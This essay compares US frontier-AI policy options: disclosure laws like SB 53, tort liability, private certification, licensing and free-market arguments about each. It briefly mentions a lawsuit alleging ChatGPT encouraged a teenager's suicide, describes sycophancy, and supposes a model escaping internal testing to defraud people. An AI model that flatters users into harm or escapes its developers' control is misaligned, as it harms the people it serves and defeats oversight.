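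In the worked example, delay can change whether it is better to wait for the signal. If waiting halves the benefit of a needed rule, from 100 to 50, the expected result of waiting falls from 9.6 to 1.6. If the benefit falls to 40, the expected result is zero. For a legislator who puts the chance of high risk at 40 percent instead of 20, acting immediately yields 16, while waiting and losing half the benefit yields 11.2. Legislators who agree about how much disclosure would reveal can therefore disagree about whether to wait for it, because their initial estimates of the risk differ.

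Climate economists have studied the same trade-off. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), their models can favour waiting when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action looks better when learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. AI could resemble either case, because researchers can test a new model in days but may need much longer to find out whether it has hidden dangerous tendencies.

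In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that under uncertainty, keeping the ability to change course has value, which they called quasi-option value (*Metis AI* (2026) summarises their work). A rule that is hard to repeal reduces that ability, and so does releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

One reply is that a legislature can require disclosure while it drafts a stricter law, and its staff will need the practice either way. Winter and Bullock add that more sweeping proposals, such as an international ban on frontier development, have no realistic chance of passing soon. Those who want such measures can support disclosure now and keep campaigning. This works if the alternative to disclosure is no law at all, but not if passing a disclosure law makes legislators feel they have dealt with the problem.

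The government's ability to act later also matters. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023, and they use the figure to argue against a broad ban on state AI laws, because Congress would be unlikely to reverse it. If they are right, Congress will also struggle to pass a new law when a disclosure shows the need for one.

Ball is more comfortable with a government that responds to events. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described democratic government as "meant to be reactive". He also thought that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years. Reacting is reasonable if smaller harms give warning of serious ones, but it offers less protection against a catastrophe that comes first.

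### Documents that leave out what matters

Another objection is that companies may publish a great deal without revealing what legislators need to know. SB 53 sets no minimum for what a safety framework must promise, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A company could in effect write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.

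That is a serious complaint about SB 53 as a safety standard, but a weaker one about its value as a source of information. If a leading developer published such a statement, legislators would learn something important and might well act on it. Vague documents are a bigger problem, because readers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones if both publish much the same assurances.

Reporting duties can also miss important events. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, yet OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear.

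The law sometimes requires developers to disclose the wrong information. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October 2026 that developers disclose how they use AI to create new models. If AI systems start to do most of the research, officials might learn more about what is coming from these disclosures than from another description of the current product's safeguards. Singer and colleagues likewise say that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

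Supporters of disclosure can reply that these are reasons to improve it. Winter and Bullock would combine public documents with confidential reports, whistleblower protection and independent audits. They would also let an agency update definitions without a new statute, accepting some loss of democratic control. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, suggest starting with the people who will use a disclosure and the decisions they have to make. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope advises it, so both have a stake in this approach. Their advice is still sound, because an official deciding whether to require stronger safeguards needs to know how often the current ones failed in testing, and a general description of company policy will not provide that.

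### What finding would justify another rule

Ball would not require official approval of safety frameworks until someone demonstrates the need for it, but he does not specify what would demonstrate it. Winter and Bullock would have governments act when it becomes clear that regulation is needed to address an "intolerable risk", which leaves much the same question open. Without an answer, opponents of a new rule can always ask for more evidence, and supporters can claim proof after any alarming incident.

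Ball's later writing shows a difficulty with this argument, because better evidence of the danger did not lead him to a stricter remedy. In *Be It Enacted*, he said there was now enough real-world evidence that frontier AI could meaningfully help people with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. It was still unknown how, when and how far the danger would materialise, but he thought the risk justified modest action. He still believed prescriptive rules would probably cause more problems than they solved, and he again proposed transparency. His position is consistent if he doubts the remedy more than the danger. But in that case legislators need evidence about whether particular rules work, which disclosures about a model's abilities will not provide.

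Winter and Bullock mention one possible solution, a conditional rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. As a hypothetical example, a law might require all large developers to pass an independent safeguard test within 90 days if two developers report models able to give expert help with a biological weapon and outside testers repeatedly defeat those models' safeguards. Legislators would debate the rule before the emergency, and Congress would not need to pass another bill for it to take effect.

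Such triggers may miss the most important danger because nobody thought to include it, and a threshold written in 2026 could soon look as dated as SB 1047's $100 million threshold. Developers might also test less to avoid triggering the rule, the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in laws based on dangerous properties. A legislature could reduce these problems by requiring certain tests, reviewing the triggers every year and keeping its power to act on other evidence, though required tests would take the law beyond pure disclosure.

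## How free-market thinkers rank disclosure against liability, licensing and standards

Free-market supporters of mandatory disclosure call it the least restrictive way for government to intervene because, unlike a law that orders certain tests, it lets the developer decide which tests to run and only requires it to publish the results. But people who distrust regulation disagree about whether disclosure should come first.

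### Why a lighter rule might be better

The argument starts from how governments make mistakes. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which applies economics to legal questions, told the White House science office that rules written for a new general-purpose technology can be both too broad and too narrow, forbidding useful products while missing the harms that occur. Unlike a company, which loses customers when its product is bad, a government can keep enforcing a bad rule however badly it works. It therefore makes sense to prefer rules that take little knowledge to write and do little damage if they are wrong.

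Compliance costs also matter, because a large company can spread them over more revenue. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), the R Street analyst quoted a remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". This could count heavily against disclosure laws, which consist largely of paperwork. The state laws mostly avoid the problem through their $500 million revenue threshold.

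A good rule should also be easy to reverse. In a November 2025 essay for Big Think, Ball wrote that regulation too often works like "a one-way ratchet", while judges can adjust their doctrines in either direction. Recent AI statutes do not fit the ratchet pattern very well. New York cut the RAISE Act's penalties to a tenth of their original level before the law took effect. Thierer noted that Colorado's legislature voted to delay a law on discrimination by AI systems because of its costs and confusing provisions.

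Finally, a regulator may come to serve the groups that lobby it, which economists call regulatory capture. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball worried about capture by AI companies and by the lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. A central AI regulator would give them all one place to lobby. The professions might, for example, ask for a rule that a licensed member must review any AI output that competes with their work. An agency that only receives documents has much less to offer these groups, because it cannot block a product.

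The six main options compare roughly as follows.

| Option | What government must know | Damage if the choice is wrong | Ease of reversal | Burden on new entrants | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | Nothing new | Preventable harm | Easy, unless the harm is permanent | None | Low |
| Disclosure | Which facts are useful | Wasted effort or false reassurance | Needs a new statute | Low, with a high revenue threshold | Low |
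| Liability after harm | What caused the harm and, under some rules, whether the company was careless | Good products withdrawn, or too little care | Courts adjust slowly, case by case | High if insurance is expensive | Low |
| Technical standards | Which precautions work | Every company takes the wrong precaution | Slow | Moderate to high | High |
| Private certification | Which certifiers are competent | Careless companies gain legal protection | Government can remove a certifier | Moderate, if joining is voluntary | Moderate, because companies choose their certifier |
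| Licensing before release | Whether each model is safe enough | Good models delayed, or dangerous ones approved | Hard once an agency and its clients depend on it | High | High |

Disclosure does well in this comparison, but passing no new law does better on nearly every criterion. Someone who cared only about restricting companies as little as possible would therefore oppose a disclosure mandate. Supporters of a mandate must argue that the information is worth the burden, and not all free-market thinkers agree that it is.

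### Existing law first

Thierer begins with existing law. He told a House subcommittee that every state has general laws it can use against real harm from AI, and he quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws cover AI like anything else. He wanted Congress to displace state rules for frontier models. Under his proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI centre would oversee the models' safety and security, with more authority and money if Congress chose to give them.

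Thierer mentioned disclosure only after that, saying Congress could also consider what "light-touch" rules might be necessary, including "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules", and test each against its costs. He did not say which of the two he preferred. His position still goes beyond doing nothing, since a federal body with new authority over model safety could become more intrusive than a duty to publish.

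ICLE calls its approach "strategic forbearance". Agencies would enforce existing law and collect evidence while legislators held off on detailed rules. ICLE's main precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which for years barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of space tourists unless a serious incident occurred. The Act required operators to tell passengers about the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain informed consent. ICLE credits it with helping to create a thriving commercial space industry.

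The precedent supports disclosure better than it supports having no mandate, but one distinction in the law is awkward for both positions. Passengers could accept a risk once they knew about it, while the aviation agency still licensed launches and enforced safety standards to protect the general public. Most people whom a catastrophic AI incident might hurt are like people living under the flight path. If Congress copied the space law closely, it would require disclosure for the sake of users and much stricter measures to protect everyone else.

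### Letting the developer choose its precautions

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a fellow at LawAI, puts liability first. He wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) in reply to a Lawfare article in which Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until better regulation arrived. Weil argued that the great advantage of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, is that it addresses the central problem directly by making developers pay for the risks they impose on others.

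An example shows why liability appeals to people who distrust regulators. Suppose two developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing $500 million in damage, and each could reduce that chance to 1 percent, cutting expected damage by $20 million. One can do this by removing dangerous material from its training data for $5 million. The other has already trained its model and would have to spend $60 million to retrain it, but it could get the same result by monitoring users for $12 million. If both expect to pay for any damage, each will choose its own cheapest method, and no official needs to know what that method is. A standard that required clean training data would cost the second company an extra $48 million for the same reduction in risk.

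In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil treats the government's lack of expertise as a reason to favour liability, whereas Ball and Bailey see much the same ignorance as a reason to favour disclosure. Both can be right, because liability gives a developer a reason to act on what it knows, and disclosure lets other people act on that knowledge too.

Liability scholars also disagree about when a careful developer should pay. In the example, the precautions still leave a 1 percent chance of damage, with an expected cost of $5 million. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, so the victims would bear that cost. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was. Weil prefers strict liability, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which courts already impose strict liability.

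Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author on the paper about regulating companies, prefers negligence because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Suppose that releasing the model would earn the developer $3 million after the cost of its precautions and give the public another $10 million in benefits that nobody pays for. Society would gain $8 million after subtracting the $5 million of expected damage. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $2 million from the release, so it would keep the model off the market.

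Weil's full scheme also requires more of the state than simple liability does. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would make developers buy more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, and would use punitive damages for risks that no insurer could cover. Both measures are meant for harms too large for the developer to pay for. But someone has to measure a model's capabilities to decide how much insurance its developer needs, which brings back part of the knowledge problem that liability was supposed to avoid.

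Support for strict liability extends well beyond free-market thinkers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has drafted a bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, including the death of more than 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The group complains that frontier developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. This complaint is directly relevant to one of Ball's alternatives to lawsuits.

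### Ball's changing view of the courts

In 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, which relied on negligence liability. After the veto, he told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was a good idea for the industry. He has since admitted that he, like many people, was confused about liability during the debate over the bill.

Ball then studied the history of liability law and disliked what he found. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, published in February 2025, describes how American judges and scholars extended strict liability to ordinary products in the mid-twentieth century, mostly without a vote by a legislature. They hoped companies would compete to be safe. Ball thought the result was a "casino" in which a few plaintiffs won enormous sums and most won nothing. Insurance premiums for doctors rose by 30 percent a year for a time, and some towns could not get insurance at all.

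Ball's leading example was a groundskeeper who developed cancer after being soaked in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, reduced to $21 million on appeal, even though the federal environmental regulator considered Roundup unlikely to cause cancer. The example is less clear than Ball made it, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the active ingredient as a probable carcinogen in 2015. It still shows that a jury and a regulator can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence.

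The following week, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggested replacing many lawsuits with contracts. AI systems acting for the buyer and the seller would negotiate who paid for which harms, so a florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. Developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. Ball thought this would probably need a disclosure mandate, since customers cannot judge the terms without basic information about a model's reliability, security and test results. Disclosure would then help private bargaining work, which is a more traditional free-market reason for it than the government's need to learn. Ball suggested that contracts could include compensation for third parties, but these bystanders would depend on terms that other people had negotiated.

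By August 2025 Ball had a better opinion of the courts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and assisted him. In *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball stressed that OpenAI had not yet answered the claims, but he saw the case as "the tort system working as designed". One underlying issue was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user even when it shouldn't. Ball pointed out that the EU's AI Act, SB 1047, Colorado's AI law and the pending SB 53 all omitted it. Legislators had tried to guess future dangers and missed this one, but a court could address it after it occurred.

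He did not withdraw his earlier criticisms, and he wanted a statute to guide judges. His own draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, lists among its purposes promoting transparency in frontier AI and reinforcing the common law, which judges develop case by case. In the Big Think essay he also argued from history that court-made law could favour a new technology as well as restrain it. When trains began to kill livestock, courts in northern states made farmers put up the fences, because the judges wanted the railways built.

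Ball became harsher on tort liability again in May 2026, when he wrote in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he despised the idea of juries "second-guessing" how companies design their algorithms, and that American tort law seemed to be moving that way. This is hard to reconcile with his praise for the Raine case, in which a jury might have to do just that. His view on catastrophic risk changed much less. In both 2025 and 2026 he thought lawsuits gave companies too little reason to prevent the largest harms, so even when he most favoured the courts, he recommended them mainly for ordinary injuries.

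### Private certifiers in exchange for legal protection

In April 2025, after his two more critical essays but before the Raine case, Ball proposed a private governance system that would rely on neither lawsuits nor a central regulator. A legislature would create a commission to license private standards bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. A frontier developer could choose one of these bodies, adopt its safety and security standards and submit to an annual audit. In return, the developer would be immune from tort suits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

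A developer that had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful would lose the protection. It would not cover claims under statutes such as civil rights law, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a system escaped during internal testing and began to defraud people. Ball also allowed for weaker versions, in which protection might stop at $500 million in damage, or courts might only presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise.

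Ball justified the exchange by comparing AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, though a power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire. He also imagined a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asked whether its owner should be liable for everything they do afterwards. The comparison with utilities is weaker for dangerous requests that a developer could recognise and refuse, because a power company cannot tell what a customer will do with the current, whereas AI companies already monitor some uses and train their models to decline others.

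Competition between certifiers was essential to the plan. Ball thought that several private bodies would find cheaper and better methods than one government agency, partly by using AI themselves. He took much of the idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The danger is that developers would all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answered that if the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every company that certifier had approved would lose its protection, so a careful company would avoid sharing a certifier with careless ones. But the commission might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, especially if several of the country's leading AI companies depended on the same certifier.

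Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and generally shares Ball's preference for private governance, raised several problems in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*. The most serious is that a company that believes it is about to release a world-transforming system may care little about future lawsuits and could leave the scheme. Government would then have to step in before release, which would require much the same expertise as the private bodies have. Leicht feared that politicians would let government's expertise decline once private certifiers were doing the everyday work.

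A disclosure mandate would partly fill this gap, because it would apply to companies that refuse certification and give officials some warning. But it would not give officials the power to stop a release, which Leicht thought might someday be necessary.

Leicht also expected national security to distort the market. A developer could argue that its secrets were unsafe with a private certifier, which is much harder to argue about the government, and favoured companies might win exemptions. If the government instead required every certifier to meet expensive security standards, few new ones could enter. This worry has become more plausible since he wrote, because the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

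His last objection was that the bargain works only while developers fear ordinary liability law. If that law became fairer, they would have less reason to accept certification, so legislators who wanted the scheme to succeed would have a reason to leave bad law in place. That law would also harm other new technologies, which would have no comparable protection. Ball's more favorable view of the courts later in 2025 strengthens this objection. If judges could be trusted to handle AI sensibly, developers would value immunity less, and it would be harder to justify to victims.

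### Standards and approval before release

ICLE uses cars to show how technical standards can outlast the technology they were written for. Federal rules assume a human driver, so in January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving vehicle. Regulators took 15 months just to seek public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without receiving a decision. ICLE would replace such rules with performance standards, under which a manufacturer might have to show that its car can stay in its lane and respond to traffic signals.

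Ball sometimes prefers a standard to paperwork too. In the private governance paper, he criticised laws that make businesses write risk assessments before they use AI, because the documents don't establish what responsible use is. He thought regulators should instead develop objective, measurable standards for their industries. Disclosure is not always the lightest option, since a hospital may find one clear accuracy requirement easier to comply with than an open-ended duty to describe its risks. For catastrophic risk, though, nobody yet has a test as straightforward as checking whether a car stays in its lane.

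Licensing attracts the most opposition. In May 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, the White House was reportedly considering government review of new models before release. Some officials wanted a process like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines. Lyons (2026) argued against the proposal for the American Enterprise Institute in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*.

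Lyons argued that researchers can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model can meet almost any request and behave in ways that nobody predicted. He doubted that a government programme could certify a model as safe if developers cannot eliminate false answers from their own models. Approval might give the public a false sense of security. It would also cost start-ups more than it would cost Anthropic or OpenAI, and he noted that OpenAI's call for licensing had surprised economists less than it surprised most people. He preferred to rely on companies' reputations and on litigation, and pointed out that Anthropic had found the danger in Mythos and restricted access without a government order.

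This example supports only part of his argument. Anthropic found the danger by testing, so a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability even if no test can show that it is safe. This difference is a good reason to doubt a certificate of safety, but a weaker reason to oppose a review that looks for a few known dangers. It also helps explain why disclosure depends less on the tests than licensing does. A developer can truthfully report what it found and what it did not look for, while a licensing official has to decide whether that is enough. Anthropic's restraint is weak evidence of what a less careful company would have done with the same model.

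Ball has not rejected licensing outright. In February 2025 he listed an FDA-like regulator, in exchange for firm limits on liability, among the "plausible compromises" for AI developers, though he thought political interference was its most glaring weakness. By April he had turned to private certifiers instead.

### When the lightest rule is the wrong one

A less restrictive rule is better only if it achieves the same end. Suppose a disclosure law costs developers $2 million and prevents $5 million in expected harm, while a safety standard costs them $30 million and prevents $100 million. The disclosure law is much less restrictive, but its net benefit is $3 million, compared with $70 million for the standard. Choosing the disclosure law would make sense only if legislators doubted the estimates for the standard. ICLE accepts the general point, since it says regulation should match the market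 failure it is meant to correct.

Disclosure, liability and licensing also serve different purposes. If a developer reports that its safeguards are weak and releases the model anyway, the report may help customers or legislators and might later serve as evidence in a lawsuit, but the model is still available. Liability can compensate people the model injures, and a licensing requirement could have kept it off the market.

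The number of companies a law covers can matter as much as the type of law. For example, a hypothetical disclosure duty that cost 100,000 businesses $50,000 each would cost $5 billion in total, while a licence that cost five frontier developers $100 million each would cost $500 million. The free-market preference for disclosure is therefore much stronger when the mandate covers only a few large companies.

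The ranking also depends on whose freedom is counted. Ball's certification scheme is voluntary for developers, and in that respect it restricts them less than a disclosure mandate. But injured bystanders would lose their right to sue, and they would have no choice about it. A classical liberal who values that right could reasonably consider mandatory disclosure the lighter intervention.

Ball no longer fully applies the least-restrictive argument to catastrophic risk. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* he opposed nearly all other AI regulation, but he wanted private institutions to stand between the state and frontier developers, with enough influence over safety to satisfy a government that would otherwise try to take control. Disclosure alone would restrict developers less, but he doubted it would satisfy a government worried about national security.

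## The free-market case against a disclosure mandate

Most free-market analysts who oppose a disclosure mandate do not oppose disclosure itself. They expect companies to disclose information when customers want it, and they think a legal duty would add costs, help the largest firms and produce little useful information. Some would rely on existing law, as Chisholm (2026) argues in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education. Others would accept a very limited mandate, or a federal one, but object to the state laws.

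### Whether competition makes companies disclose

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Suppose three developers sell models with safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each developer knows its own score. Buyers know the three scores but not which model has which, and they pay more for a model they expect to be safer.

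If three developers with scores of 90, 60 and 30 all stay silent, buyers assume that each model scores the average, 60. The developer with 90 therefore gains by proving its score. Buyers then know that the two silent developers average only 45, so the developer with 60 gains by proving its score too. The last developer can stay silent, but buyers now know that its score is 30. Economists call this process unraveling. If it works, a mandate only forces the worst developer to disclose a score that buyers have already inferred.

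The argument works only under certain conditions, one of which is that developers lose little by disclosing. Suppose a developer that discloses loses the equivalent of 20 points. The best developer still discloses, because it ends up with 70 rather than the 60 it would get by keeping quiet. The middle one would get 40 by disclosing and 45 by keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell it from the worst. A frontier developer has usually run its safety tests already, so publishing the results takes little staff time, though it may also help rivals or give a plaintiff evidence.

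Voluntary disclosure also depends on how much buyers care about safety. If safety makes up only a tenth of what they pay for, the best developer gains 3 points from disclosure instead of 30, and the middle one gains 1.5 instead of 15. If disclosure costs 2 points, the best developer still discloses but the middle one does not, and the process stops there. A hospital cares a great deal whether a model gives accurate answers about drugs, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen.

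Finally, buyers must be able to check what they are told. If the worst developer can claim a score of 90 and nobody can test the claim, buyers will ignore all such claims, including true ones. So even the theory of voluntary disclosure depends on something that punishes or exposes lies, such as fraud law or an independent auditor. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute described one possible check in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Most frontier developers have voluntarily agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before launch. Londoño, who was arguing against licensing, thought these agreements gave some confidence that someone independent had checked the companies' claims. The agreements help buyers only if the test results become public.

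The evidence suggests that unraveling in AI has stopped well short of full disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and not much above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. If withholding information hurt companies much, the others should have moved quickly to match IBM. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

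The fall from 58 is probably somewhat misleading, because the 2025 edition changed many of its indicators and added new companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The index also covers many topics that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as energy use and the pay of data workers, so a low score does not mean that a company is hiding dangerous test results.

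The index is more informative on safety tests. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions may do well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Buyers therefore get results they cannot check, and the theory predicts that they will come to ignore such results.

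Two of the findings favour opponents of a mandate, because they suggest that markets and a good ranking can bring about quite a lot of disclosure without one. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and business customers are the buyers most likely to ask hard questions before they sign a contract. In 2024 the index, a private ranking with no legal force, also prompted companies to publish new information on an average of almost 17 of its indicators.

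In a post quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, Anthropic counters that without SB 53, competition could increasingly push developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure as models improve. Lawfare adds that the law also covers companies that never disclosed much, such as xAI.

Buyers can infer less from xAI's silence than from the silence in the three-developer example, though an opponent of a mandate could argue that they can already infer what they need. Buyers in the example could put the silent developer at exactly 30 only because they knew all three scores in advance. Nobody has such a list for frontier models, so a silent company might be at 30 or at 3. A cautious hospital can buy from someone else, but the silence doesn't help a legislator who wants to know what the company's tests found.

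### Who pays for the paperwork

Thierer told Congress that "paperwork favors the powerful", a general point about regulation. Matt Perault of a16z explains in more detail how this happens. A disclosure law punishes inaccurate or incomplete statements, so a company has to find the information, check it and have lawyers approve it. The largest platforms may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may have none, and the few people who would prepare its disclosure are also trying to finish a product. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault concludes that mandates will concentrate the market over time, and that a legislature should pass one only if the public benefit clearly exceeds the cost to start-ups.

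Economists who study lobbying add a reason for suspicion. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* describes AI regulation as an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". The phrase comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they closed legal competitors. In AI, the suspicion would be that safety campaigners supply the moral case while an established developer hopes to burden its rivals. Anthropic looks like a natural bootlegger because it backed SB 53 and already published most of what the law requires. The law makes more sense as a way to burden other large developers that disclose less than as a way to keep out start-ups, since it binds Anthropic and exempts most of the start-ups that might someday challenge it.

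In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute estimated the cost of the paperwork that AI legislation would require. He had chatbots play a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate how many hours the work would take. He then compared their answers with official estimates, which are often inaccurate. A 2018 federal audit found that one agency had underestimated the burden of a form by as much as $270 million, and that another had overestimated by more than 12 million hours.

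| Rule | Who it would cover | Official estimate | Chatbots' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule proposed under Biden | At most 15 companies with advanced models or computing clusters | 333 hours per company a year | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | Frontier developers | None cited | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
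| California's AB 1018, July 2025 version | Makers and users of automated decision systems | None per private company | Mostly $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years |

The California estimate is the largest. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) is about AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in hiring, lending, housing and much else, not SB 53. California's water board warned that AB 1018 might cover Excel workbooks. Thierer cited the estimate to Congress when he warned that state AI rules could be costlier than Europe's.

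Rinehart asked four chatbots to estimate the hours of work AB 1018 would require and let each choose its own wage rates. He multiplied hours by wages and converted ten years of costs into a present value. The results ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per company, a 13-fold spread. One chatbot's wage breakdown did not add up to the rate it had used. When he multiplied the costs by the number of businesses that might be covered, the economy-wide total ranged from billions to low trillions of dollars. Rinehart calls the figures rough and says the economy-wide numbers are sure to be too high.

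Rinehart's (2025) estimate for the RAISE Act, in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, is much more relevant. He put the first-year burden at roughly one full-time employee. At $250 an hour, the top of the range that one chatbot used for AB 1018, 2,810 hours would cost about $700,000, or 0.14 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The estimate may be too high for the law New York adopted, because the version he tested also included third-party audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. However, it leaves out indirect costs such as delayed releases, which could easily matter more to a developer than the lawyers' time.

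Judging by these numbers, which come from a critic of the laws, a disclosure mandate costs little when it covers only very large companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that an earlier amendment had limited SB 53's large developers to those with more than $100 million in revenue, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The final figure is $500 million, as McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) confirms. A start-up whose models stay below 10²⁶ training operations has no obligations to the state under the law. Companies above the thresholds have already done some of the work, since a system card can satisfy the duty to report on a new model, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

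Opponents can reasonably doubt that the exemptions will last. A frontier AI bill published by the Illinois General Assembly contains a finding that smaller companies' models may someday pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A founder who expects to grow, or an investor who funds that growth, may therefore care about the law years before it applies. This is a fair argument against lowering the thresholds but a rather weak objection to the present laws, because a later legislature could regulate small developers whether or not an earlier one had regulated large ones.

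Perault offers a narrower mandate. Anyone who releases a base model, the general model on which others build, would have to publish a short fact sheet called AI Model Facts. It could list the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, its results on standard benchmarks, the company's headquarters and links to the terms of service. The developer would update the sheet if it learned that something important was wrong. A start-up that only adapts someone else's base model would not have to describe how the original developer trained it. Perault compares the scheme to domain name registration, which requires a few undisputed facts. He chose such facts partly because he thinks courts would strike down a duty to publish opinions about speculative risks.

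The fact sheet would probably help a customer choose between two chatbots. It is nearly useless for assessing catastrophic risk, because none of the suggested items would show whether a model can help with a biological weapon or whether its safeguards work. Perault's proposal also has no revenue threshold, so a five-person company that trained a small base model would have to publish AI Model Facts, though it would have no duties under SB 53. The burden on that company would be slight, but the proposal would apply to many more start-ups than the law he is trying to improve on.

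### Forms instead of knowledge

Even a mandate that costs little can be a bad one if nobody learns anything from it. A policy analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as quoted in Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. The Reason Foundation, which on balance likes the law, objects that companies must file the quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed. Rinehart objected that the RAISE Act focused on the model, while companies increasingly relied on external filters, human oversight and live monitoring to stop misuse. Their disclosures might then describe the less important part of the system.

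The economist Roland Fryer's March 2026 Wall Street Journal column, *The Economics of Regulating AI*, begins with the same information asymmetry that led Ball and Bailey to support disclosure. A regulator cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the company knows this and acts strategically. If ordered to describe itself, such a company may just produce a description that is well written but uninformative. Fryer, who teaches at Harvard and is a fellow of the free-market Manhattan Institute, also reports that companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that chose more fairly than people did, because the legal risk was not worth it.

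Fryer would let each company choose between two regulatory tracks, audited transparency or strict liability. The idea comes from the economics of contracts. An insurer that offers both a high-deductible and a low-deductible policy can learn something about its customers from which one they pick, without asking how healthy they are.

The choice between liability and audits could reveal a developer's risk. Suppose a careful developer expects to cause $10 million of harm a year and a careless one expects to cause $80 million. The audited track costs either of them $30 million and, for simplicity, protects them from lawsuits. The careful developer would choose liability because it expects to pay $10 million instead of $30 million, while the careless one would choose audits. Officials who could not have measured either company's risk would then know which one to watch, and the careful company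 would save $20 million.

Which track a developer chooses depends heavily on what each one costs it. Suppose auditors insist on repairs, so the audited track costs the careful developer only $5 million and the careless one $100 million. The careful developer now chooses audits and the careless one chooses liability, the reverse of the first case. Fryer's menu reduces what government has to know, but officials still need a fair idea of how the cost of an audit varies with risk before they can interpret anyone's choice.

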